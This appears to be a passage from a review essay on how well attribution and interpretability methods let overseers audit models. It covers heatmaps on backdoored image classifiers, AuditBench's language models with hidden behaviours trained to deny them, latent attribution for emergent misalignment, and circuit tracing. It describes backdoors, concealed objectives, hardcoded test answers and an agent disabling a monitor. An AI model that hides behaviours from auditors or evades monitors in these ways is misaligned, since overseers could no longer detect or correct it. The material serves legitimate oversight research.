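The methods flagged almost all of the ten networks with drastic changes, such as training on very noisy images. Most of those networks were also noticeably less accurate, so an ordinary accuracy test would have exposed them. The other 14 had subtler faults. Six had a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Four were trained on photographs with the correct category's number printed in a corner, one on photographs with blurred faces, and three without any photographs from one of the categories, such as backpacks.

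| Method | Backdoor (of 6) | Printed number (of 4) | Blurred faces (of 1) | Missing category (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Integrated gradients flagged all four networks that relied on printed numbers, although none of the 50 photographs had a number on it. This is the most encouraging result for heatmaps in any of these experiments, because an overseer wouldn't need to suspect numbers or have a photograph with one. But she would need a dozen normal networks of the same design, which nobody has for a large new model. A flag also shows only that a network is unusual. The methods flagged networks trained to resist noise, so an overseer would still have to work out whether a flagged network was faulty.

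The same method flagged one of the six backdoored networks. A thirteenth normal network would rank above the other twelve about one time in 13, so a single flag among six could easily be luck. Guided backpropagation did better on backdoors and worse on printed numbers. An overseer who doesn't know what kind of fault she is looking for can't choose between the two methods, and running every method would produce more false alarms.

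Denain and Steinhardt then tried an easier task, checking whether 40 images on which the altered network behaved abnormally had higher anomaly scores than 40 ordinary ones. When the images contained backdoor triggers, all four attribution methods separated the two groups almost perfectly, scoring between 0.94 and 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. The methods also did fairly well with the network trained on blurred faces, scoring 0.76 to 0.87 on pictures of people with harmonicas, which are hard to recognise if the face is blurred. For the missing categories, most scores were still close to chance.

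The backdoor result is weaker evidence than it looks. Each map was computed for the category the network had chosen, and a trigger makes a backdoored network choose a different category from the normal ones. Its map may have stood out only because it was for a different category. Anyone who had the triggered image could have seen the network's wrong answer without computing a map. Denain and Steinhardt acknowledge that their test is easier than real auditing, where an auditor has to anticipate the inputs on which a model will fail.

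### Finding the input that gives a fault away

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted backdoors in two image classifiers and tested heatmaps only on these networks, using images that contained the triggers. One backdoor made the network label a photograph "bullfrog" about 96 per cent of the time when a smiley face appeared anywhere in it. They computed maps for 100 photographs with triggers, using 16 attribution methods, and measured how closely each map matched the area the trigger covered.

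The baseline was a simple edge detector, which uses nothing the network has learned. Only deletion, also called occlusion, consistently beat it. Five other methods, including the plain gradient and LIME, did modestly better than the edge detector on average, but integrated gradients and relevance propagation did not.

The measure is strict, since a map that highlighted only half of the smiley face would score lower even though a person would probably understand it. Denain and Steinhardt read the same results as showing that most methods found roughly the right place. Still, an edge detector would outline a smiley face in any photograph, whether or not the network responded to it. The one clear success, deletion, is also the method closest to an experiment. Casper and colleagues warn, though, that deletion has trouble with very small or very large features, and with features that matter only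 in combination.

In all three studies, heatmaps were most informative when the researchers already had an input that triggered the fault. Adebayo and colleagues advise engineers that, to confirm that a network relies on a visible signal, they need images that contain the suspected signal and maps computed for the category it is tied to. An engineer therefore has to guess both the signal and the category before a heatmap can confirm the fault.

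The rarer the signal, the greater this obstacle is. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag, so someone who looked at 14 of them at random would have had a better than 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one tag. Casper and colleagues put their patches on one training image in 3,000, so the same chance of seeing a patch would require looking at about 9,000 images. Computing maps for a whole collection and grouping them, as SpRAy does, makes the search more practical. But grouping doesn't help if the trigger isn't in the collection, and someone who plants a backdoor has no reason to leave examples in it.

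Casper and colleagues therefore also tested methods that need no example of the trigger and instead construct an image from scratch to produce a chosen output. They showed the images to 1,000 people, who had to pick the true trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. The best methods did clearly better than that but still left people wrong more often than right. None of them worked when the trigger was a style applied to the whole image, such as a wood grain texture. Real faults may be even harder to find, because planting a backdoor tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and response.

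All of these experiments used models whose builders had not tampered with the heatmaps, but people can alter a model so that its heatmaps are misleading about what it relies on.

### AuditBench

Image classifiers are very different from the models that overseers now worry about. AuditBench, by Sheshadri and colleagues, is a more up-to-date collection of 56 language models with planted faults. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or writing code that passes impossible tests by hardcoding the answers. The researchers trained some models on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour, then trained all of them not to confess to it.

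The auditor is an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which can chat with a model and use one extra tool. It succeeds if any of its ten final guesses describes the hidden behaviour. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. Many of the successes involved behaviours, such as flattery, that show up in almost any conversation.

The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent without examining the model's internals. A second AI model writes many varied openings, which the audited model continues as plain text, outside the usual chat format. The next two tools, at 53.2 and 51.6 per cent, also generate large numbers of inputs. One has the model write what a user might say next, and the other supplies the first few words of the model's answer.

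White-box tools, which use the model's internal activity, helped less. For models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. For models trained on conversations and given the same weaker training, the tools changed the rate by about one point. With the stronger training, which also penalised the model for examples of confession, the agent did three to four points worse with the tools than with chat alone.

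The white-box tools available to the agent were sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, a method that reads the model's intermediate predictions from its middle layers, and two kinds of steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's internal activity. None was an input heatmap, which scores the words of a prompt, so AuditBench provides no direct evidence about such heatmaps. Its results do suggest where they would perform poorly.

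One of the hidden behaviours is to give only positive feedback to users who are researchers at Anthropic, and to treat everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through chat alone, and none of the white-box tools helped. Another tool let the agent have the model write users' messages, and some of these imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then made the same claim in its own conversations and saw the model's feedback change. With this tool, it identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

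As with the smiley face, the hard part was finding the input that exposed the fault. A heatmap of an ordinary conversation couldn't have marked the claim, because the claim wasn't there. Once the agent had made the claim, a heatmap might have marked it, but by then the agent could also delete it and see whether the praise stopped.

White-box tools sometimes gave the agent the idea it was missing. For one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's active latents had labels related to regulation and AI governance, even though the prompts were generic and did not target the behaviour. But the agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two input-generating tools.

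### Good tools and failed audits

A tool can also produce the right evidence and still not help. Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether each tool's output contained useful information about the hidden behaviour, and then whether the agent did better with the tool. The two results often differed, which they call the tool-to-agent gap.

Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. Sheshadri and colleagues write in their summary of the work that agents often use a productive tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary chat. Versions in which a second model generated the inputs automatically avoided much of this problem, which is partly why they did so well.

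Other tools misled the agent. Steering models towards honesty made them confess to misalignment they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false confessions. Its success rate fell to 22.3 per cent, well below its rate with chat alone. Heatmaps that mark a tag whether or not the network uses it could mislead an auditor similarly.

In other cases, the agent saw the evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. For the model that hardcodes test answers, the sparse autoencoder returned latents about the input and output formats of programming competitions. The agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code and never checked for hardcoding. For a model that becomes steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, a tool's written summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the agent still reported flattery.

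More capable agents may make fewer of these mistakes, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap could narrow. The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training of this kind leaves readable traces inside a model. Even so, a tool still needs to be tested with the auditor who will use it. In Adebayo and colleagues' study, the people who knew about the possible signals saw the heatmaps and still gave the faulty classifiers a 3.

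## Attribution to a model's internal features

Most of the failures so far come from methods that score pixels or words, and a defender of attribution can reply that these are the wrong things to score. A single pixel means very little, and scores for an agent's prompt will miss a motive that the agent acquired in training, because the motive isn't in the prompt. But the motive might show up in the model's internal activity, which researchers can also score. If those scores identify what drove a behaviour, premise 3 is false for at least some attribution methods.

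### Sparse autoencoders and latents

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers. Single numbers are hard to interpret because models seem to represent more concepts than they have numbers, so each number helps represent many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder, one of the tools in CHIVE and AuditBench, is a separate network that learns to rebuild the list as a sum of a few directions, called latents, chosen from a very large set. To find out what a latent represents, researchers usually look at the texts on which it is most active and label it with whatever those texts have in common.

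OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) uses latents to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad answers in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. The researchers looked for latents that had become more active after such training. One responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains, so they called it the "misaligned persona" latent. When they steered the original model by adding the latent's direction to its activity, it gave misaligned answers. Removing that direction from the badly trained models reduced such answers.

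This procedure requires two closely related models, one of which misbehaves. A latent can also become more active without causing anything. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) examined descriptions of the latents with the largest increases or decreases in activity. Most of these latents seemed unrelated to alignment and responded to things like particular tokens or the structure of a conversation.

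### OpenAI's latent attribution

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) used attribution to choose which latents to steer. Their method starts from the question of whether a completion, the text that a model writes after a prompt, would have been less probable if a given latent had been at its average level.

effect of a latent = *L*(latent set to its average) − *L*(latent as it was)

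*L* is the completion's log-loss, which rises as the completion becomes less probable. A positive effect therefore means that the latent made the completion more likely. Measuring this directly takes a separate run of the model for every latent, and OpenAI's autoencoder typically has two million. Dupre la Tour and Mossing estimate it from the gradient instead:

score = −(*g* · *d*) × ((*a* − *ā*) · *d*)

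Here *d* is the latent's direction, *a* is the model's activity at one token of the prompt, *ā* is the average activity over many prompts, and *g* is the gradient of *L* with respect to the activity. Each dot product measures how far one list of numbers extends along another. The formula is gradient times input, with the input measured from a baseline and latents in place of pixels.

Suppose a latent's activity at some token is 3 and its average is 1. If the gradient along its direction is −0.5 for a misaligned completion, the score is 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the gradient is 0.1 for an aligned completion of the same prompt, the score is −0.1 × 2 = −0.2. The difference is 1.2. If the gradients stay constant, setting the latent to its average would divide the odds of the misaligned completion relative to the aligned one by about 3.3 (*e* to the power 1.2).

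The researchers average the scores over all the tokens of a prompt, subtract the aligned completion's average from the misaligned completion's, and average the differences over many pairs. The subtraction supplies a foil, as in the contrastive maps for two words. But the model's activity on the prompt is identical in both runs, so it can't explain why only one run went wrong. Random choices of words caused that difference. The scores concern why the misaligned completion was as likely as it was, which suits overseers because they mostly ask about rates.

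Dupre la Tour and Mossing give two reasons to expect attribution to latents to work better than saliency maps. Latents are often interpretable, and the same latents recur across tokens and prompts. An investigator can therefore average a latent's scores over many prompts to reduce noise from the choice of wording. Pixel scores can't be usefully averaged across photographs, because the same position shows unrelated things in each one. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also distinguish their scores from plain gradients, which identify latents that could make a completion more likely if someone activated them. A high attribution score also requires the latent to have been active on the prompt, so they recommend using completions that the model actually produced.

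As with pixels, the estimate is poor if the gradient changes between the latent's actual level and its average, for example where the output has flattened out. Dupre la Tour and Mossing suggest integrated gradients or relevance propagation for such cases.

The average level is also a baseline, so it has the usual problem of hidden foils. If researchers computed the average on the misaligned model itself, a latent that training had increased equally on every prompt would always be at its average and score zero.

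### Two case studies and one latent

The first case study used a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. The researchers collected 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned completions and took the 100 latents with the largest differences in attribution. Many were related to misalignment. To interpret the latents, they listed the tokens whose directions were closest to each latent's. These tokens included "outrage", "murdering" and "fraudulent" for three of the highest-ranked latents.

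They then tested each of the 100 latents by steering, with GPT-5 grading the new completions. Removing some made the misaligned model behave better, and adding some to a separate, well-behaved model made it behave worse. For comparison, they tested the 100 latents whose activity differed most between the two models. The attribution list contained more latents that changed behaviour, and its average effect was larger. They also showed how much random latents typically changed behaviour, an important control because pushing a model's activity in any direction can disturb its answers.

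In the second case study, a model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. With 148 pairs of completions, attribution again found more effective latents than comparing activity did.

The same latent ranked first in both studies. Steering with it also had the largest effect, increasing misalignment by 53 per cent in the first study and undesirable validation by 40 per cent in the second. Giving malicious answers and agreeing too readily with a user look like different faults, and the method was not set up to look for a connection between them. A heatmap of either model's prompts could hardly have revealed one.

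The tokens closest to this latent's direction were dramatic and mostly negative, such as "screaming", "unacceptable" and "revolt". GPT-5 described the texts that activated it most as long political arguments, but described completions steered with it as provocative, aggressive and incendiary. The researchers named it the "provocative" feature.

### Predicting the effect of an intervention

These case studies show that attribution can find latents worth testing, but not how accurate the scores are across latents in general. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tried to measure that accuracy in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used GPT-2 Small, a very small and old model, with an autoencoder that has 32,768 latents, and took sentences from film reviews. They trained classifiers to predict a review's sentiment from the latents, and scored each latent's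 contribution to the classifiers' output. They then steered 116 latents and measured how much this changed GPT-2's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful".

The rank correlation between a latent's SHAP score and the size of its effect was 0.26 for one classifier and 0.28 for the other. The signs of the scores did not predict whether steering a latent would push GPT-2 towards "wonderful" or "awful". For the more complex classifier, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input agreed with one another much better than SHAP scores matched effect sizes, with correlations from 0.42 to 0.80 between methods, so an investigator who took their agreement as confirmation would have been overconfident.

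Part of the gap may arise because the scores described a classifier, while the experiments measured GPT-2's own output, and a latent can be important to one but not the other. Dupre la Tour and Mossing avoid this problem by scoring latents for their effect on the model's own completions.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also found that, among active latents, scores for a single sentence predicted the direction of an effect better than scores averaged over sentences, so averaging can remove information as well as noise. It may remove less when all the examples show the same behaviour, as they did at OpenAI. The methods also detected additions much better than removals. When the researchers appended a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, the scores identified the changed latents with an accuracy of 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing. When they deleted a sentence's only emotional word, the accuracy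 was 0.52. Latent scores therefore seem to have the same trouble as heatmaps with absences, such as the missing notice in Claude Opus 4.7's prompt.

Other ways of picking latents have similar problems. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) measured how well sets of latents matched a model's activity and how much the output changed when researchers removed them. Sets with a better than median match had a larger than median effect only 54 per cent of the time.

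A weak correlation can still be useful for narrowing two million latents down to 100, as long as somebody tests the 100. But any important latents that scored too low to make the list will go untested.

### Matryoshka attribution

Matryoshka Attribution, the technique that Arora and colleagues designed around tasks the user chooses, gets its scores from interventions instead of a single gradient. It works on any set of internal components, such as neurons, latents or the connections between larger parts of a model, and needs pairs of inputs with different answers, such as "3 + 4 =" and "3 + 5 =". Training repeats four steps:

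1. Draw a random budget *k*, the number of components to keep.
2. Give each component a weight between 0 and 1, with higher weights for higher scores, so that the weights add up to *k*.
3. Run the model on the first input, but blend each component's value with its value on the second input. A component with weight 0.9 keeps 90 per cent of its own value.
4. Adjust the scores so that the model comes closer to giving the first input's answer.

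The weight of a component is σ(*s* + *c*), where *s* is its score, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and *c* is the constant that makes the weights add up to the budget. For example, with scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2 and a budget of 2, *c* is 0 and the weights are 0.88, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.12. A larger budget raises every weight, so the components that the method would keep on a small budget are also among those it would keep on a larger one. The method is named after nesting dolls for this reason.

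After one training step, the scores are expected to be close to a reweighted version of integrated gradients. Further training can correct them, because each step measures the effect of running the model with the low-scoring components mostly replaced.

Arora and colleagues' method leads the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark with an average score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the next entry. The benchmark keeps only the highest-scoring components, replaces the rest with their values on the second input, and measures how strongly the model still favours the first answer. A result of 1 means it favours that answer as strongly as the complete model does. The leading entry scored connections between parts of the model rather than latents, but the method also did better than its rivals on this measure in Arora and colleagues' own tests on latents.

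A score of 5.6 is strange for a measure of faithfulness, because it means the selected components favour the right answer far more strongly than the whole model does. This can happen when the replaced components had been working against the right answer. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has no upper limit and gives most of its weight to large sets of components. They therefore propose a second measure that rewards small sets. On that measure, their method matches or slightly beats integrated gradients for some kinds of component and falls slightly behind for others. They also found that methods sometimes disagreed with published accounts of which components GPT-2 uses for a grammatical task.

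For oversight, the method's main limitation is that the user must supply the paired inputs and a way of scoring the answer. This is easy for arithmetic. But to study an agent that disabled a monitor, an investigator would have to write a second situation in which the agent would have left the monitor on, and to do that she would already need to know much of what she wanted to find out.

### Attribution graphs

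Latent attribution and Matryoshka Attribution both return a ranked list. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a method developed at Anthropic that also shows how latents influence one another. The researchers first train a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and imitates what the neurons in a layer compute. They then build a replacement model in which the transcoder's latents replace the neurons. For each prompt, they add a correction that makes the replacement model match the original exactly, and they hold fixed the attention weights that move information between tokens.

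With these parts fixed, the influence between latents becomes a simple multiplication:

influence of latent *s* on latent *t* = activity of *s* × weight of the connection from *s* to *t*

The influences arriving at a latent add up to its total input. If one latent has activity 2 and a connection of weight 1.5, it contributes 3, and if another contributes −1, the total is 2. An attribution graph shows the latents as points and the influences as arrows. Full graphs can have millions of arrows, so software removes the least influential parts. The pruned graph typically has a tenth as many points and explains 20 per cent less of the behaviour.

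For example, a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph contains a path from each of "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to latents for producing that word's first letter, and from there to the answer. The graph is much closer to an explanation than a heatmap highlighting the same three words, because it includes the intermediate steps.

Ameisen and colleagues treat the graphs as hypotheses that need to be tested by experiment. When they switched off one latent and measured the effect on another, the graph's estimate had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. This is far higher than the correlations for GPT-2, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. One layer after a change, the replacement model responded much as the original did, but the discrepancies grew with every further layer.

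Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps, and the gaps are substantial. The best-known gap arises because the method holds attention fixed. Asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "B". The graph traced this answer to the letter "B" in the list of options. It omitted how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step depended on where the model attended.

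Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to cover this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They split each attention score into contributions from pairs of latents, one at the token receiving information and one at the token supplying it. For the question about the war, they found attention heads that attend to latents for a correct answer. When they suppressed those latents at option B and added them at another option, the model's answer changed. The extension doesn't automatically show why the heads didn't attend to other tokens, which can be half of the explanation because tokens compete for attention.

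A second gap is the correction that makes the replacement match the original, which enters the graph as error points with no inputs and no meaning. In one request garbled to disguise its purpose, almost every point on the garbled words was an error, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. An overseer is likely to care about such unusual prompts. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to image generators, found that errors carried 30 per cent of the input to latents in the part of the model that handles the image, compared with 46 per cent for other latents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that the circuits of latents that one group of researchers actually interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

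Standard graphs also leave out inactive latents. Haiku has latents for declining to answer, which familiar names suppress. To explain why Haiku made something up about a person, an investigator needs to know why these latents were off.

The replacement model can reach the right answer through different steps than the original model. With one kind of transcoder, a prompt about capitals produced a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark latents that reinforced each other over several layers. The kind that Ameisen and colleagues prefer merged the chain into a single early step, which is easier to read but may not be how the original model works. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the correction that makes the two models match is specific to one prompt, so the match isn't guaranteed on any other.

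### Criteria for a mechanistic explanation

Whether these results count as explanations depends on the standard. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose four criteria for explanations that come from looking inside a model:

- It is model-level if it concerns the neural network itself and not the larger system around it, such as the tools an agent can use or the software that picks its next word.
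- It is ontic if it refers to things that really exist in the model. An idealisation that merely helps people make predictions doesn't qualify.
- It is causal-mechanistic if it follows a continuous chain from cause to effect, step by step. A correlation, a general law or a statement of purpose isn't enough.
- It is falsifiable if it makes predictions that an experiment could prove wrong.

They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An account is behaviourally faithful if it predicts the model's outputs, and explanatorily faithful only if its intermediate steps match the model's own.

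| Criterion | Latent attribution with steering | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | Yes | Yes |
| Ontic | If the model itself uses the latent's direction | As far as the replacement works like the original |
| Causal-mechanistic | No, it covers one step in the middle | Partly, with gaps at attention and errors |
| Falsifiable | Yes | Yes |

The ontic criterion is harder to meet than it looks. A latent's direction exists in the sense that researchers can add it to a model's activity, but the same is true of any other direction. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that choosing a sparse autoencoder commits researchers to the theory that concepts are directions and that only a few are active at a time. The results also depend on the tool. Ameisen and colleagues took twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found that no latent was active on all of them. They also found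 that latents became more specialised as the transcoders got larger. If the number of latents for a concept depends on the transcoder's size, it isn't clear that any one of them is a unit the model uses.

Latent attribution fails the causal-mechanistic criterion. It identifies the provocative latent as important but doesn't show what in the prompt activated it or how it led to a particular answer. It could still satisfy premise 2, which requires only an answer to an overseer's question or a necessary part of one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves say that the best explanation depends on its intended use, and that a rough one may be enough for steering a model but not for guaranteeing its safety.

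A perfect mechanistic explanation could also leave an overseer's questions unanswered, such as what an action was for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast mechanisms with statements of purpose, among other things. The overseer would have to find the purpose in the mechanism, for instance as a latent that represents a goal and affects behaviour in many situations. The model-level criterion also leaves out a lot. Mythos 5 published its package over a long series of actions, using outside tools and reacting to their results. A graph for one token would cover only a tiny part of that process.

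### Scores, labels and steering

OpenAI's account of the provocative latent has three ingredients, and an overseer who received only one of them would learn very different things.

From the score alone, she would know that one latent out of two million probably made the bad completions more likely, but not what that latent represents or whether the estimate was accurate.

With only the label, she would know that the model contains a direction associated with provocative writing. Most models presumably do, since their training data includes political arguments, and having such a direction doesn't imply that it causes anything.

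She would learn much more from steering, namely that adding this direction makes a model misbehave more often and that removing it makes one misbehave less. This generalisation describes what would happen under an intervention, so it meets Woodward's conditions even if nobody has labelled the latent. It also begins to show what change would remove the behaviour. The label helps her guess where else the behaviour might occur.

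Most of the explanation therefore comes from steering, but steering only shows what a latent can do when someone changes its activation, sometimes by more than the model ever would by itself. OpenAI calls the technique a "blunt instrument", because at strengths that produce misalignment the model's answers are sometimes incoherent. A latent that makes a well-behaved model malicious when added did not necessarily cause another model's malicious answers. Removing it from the misaligned model gives better evidence, but this still tests new completions rather than the original answers.

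The score is meant to fill this gap by estimating how much the latent contributed to completions the model actually produced. An answer to "why did it do that?" would be incomplete without this information, so a good estimate is a necessary part of the answer in the sense of premise 2. This is an exception to premise 3, and a more important one than deletion, because latents can represent things that aren't in the prompt. But the exception holds only when the estimate is accurate, and to check this someone has to set the latent to its average and run the model again. This is impractical for two million latents, but a shortlist of 100 takes 100 runs per completion, and once the overseer has those results she no longer needs the scores.

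### Misleading labels

A wrong label can lead to a wrong conclusion from a correct experiment. Ameisen and colleagues could check their labels for latents involved in addition by running every possible sum, and they found numerous mistakes. For instance, they had labelled one latent as representing a sum ending in 5, when it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The example texts fitted both labels. They expect that distinguishing between dozens of latents related to refusal would be much harder.

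Someone who had seen only the texts that activate the provocative latent might have called it "political argument" and would probably have missed its connection with flattering a user's beliefs.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) proposes a test for this problem in image models. A latent may be active on images with some attribute only because those images share a background. The test changes the attribute alone and checks whether the latent responds in the expected direction. This is the same intervention as painting out the hospital tag, with the latent's activity as the output.

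### Behaviours that nobody has noticed

Latent attribution begins with completions that somebody has already judged bad, so it can't provide the first sign of a problem. It also works best when the same prompt sometimes leads to good behaviour and sometimes to bad. If a model always misbehaves on a prompt, there are no aligned completions for comparison, and if it misbehaves once in 10,000 runs, collecting 35 pairs takes about 350,000 runs.

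*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) offers a partial workaround for this. Wu and Che train a shared dictionary of latents on several known models, use it to reconstruct a new model's activity, and train a second dictionary on what the first fails to reconstruct. An auditor can then look through the second dictionary's latents without having a particular behaviour in mind. To test the method, Wu and Che planted odd objectives in two models, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand. The latent for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs of their ranking test. They also tried two existing methods on one of the models, and neither ranked the planted objective first.

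The method finds what is unusual about a model, which may not be what is wrong with it. If all the known models shared a fault, it would go into the shared dictionary and the method would miss it. Planted objectives, such as those in AuditBench, may also stand out more than natural ones, and even there sparse autoencoders helped less than tools that generate inputs. The search also doesn't depend on attribution scores, which would become useful only after it had found something to explain.

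### Several accounts of one model

More than one account can fit the same behaviour. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined latents that became less active after training on bad advice. The latent whose activity fell most was associated with clear, practical explanations and was most active at the start of the assistant's turn. Restoring this "assistant persona" latent brought misalignment below 1 per cent in every misaligned model tested, without making the answers incoherent.

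Emergent misalignment has at least three candidate explanations: a villainous persona became stronger, a provocative style took over, or the helpful assistant faded. They could all be true. OpenAI suggests that some latents drive misalignment while others protect against it, because suppressing many of the latents that restored good behaviour did little to cause bad behaviour. But the explanations imply different remedies, and steering supports each explanation.

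In other cases, the accounts can't all be true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite two research groups that studied the same model on the same algorithmic task and proposed contradictory mechanisms, both of which had seemed valid. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend preferring explanations that are simple, hard to adjust to fit contrary results, and able to predict observations their inventors didn't have.

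For emergent misalignment, researchers could test one such prediction, about how the latents interact, by holding the assistant latent at its normal level in a healthy model while adding the provocative one. The model should still turn malicious if the provocative latent drives misalignment by itself, but should stay helpful if that latent works by displacing the assistant one. Attribution scores computed on the original completions can't distinguish these possibilities, because the model produced those completions without the assistant latent held in place.
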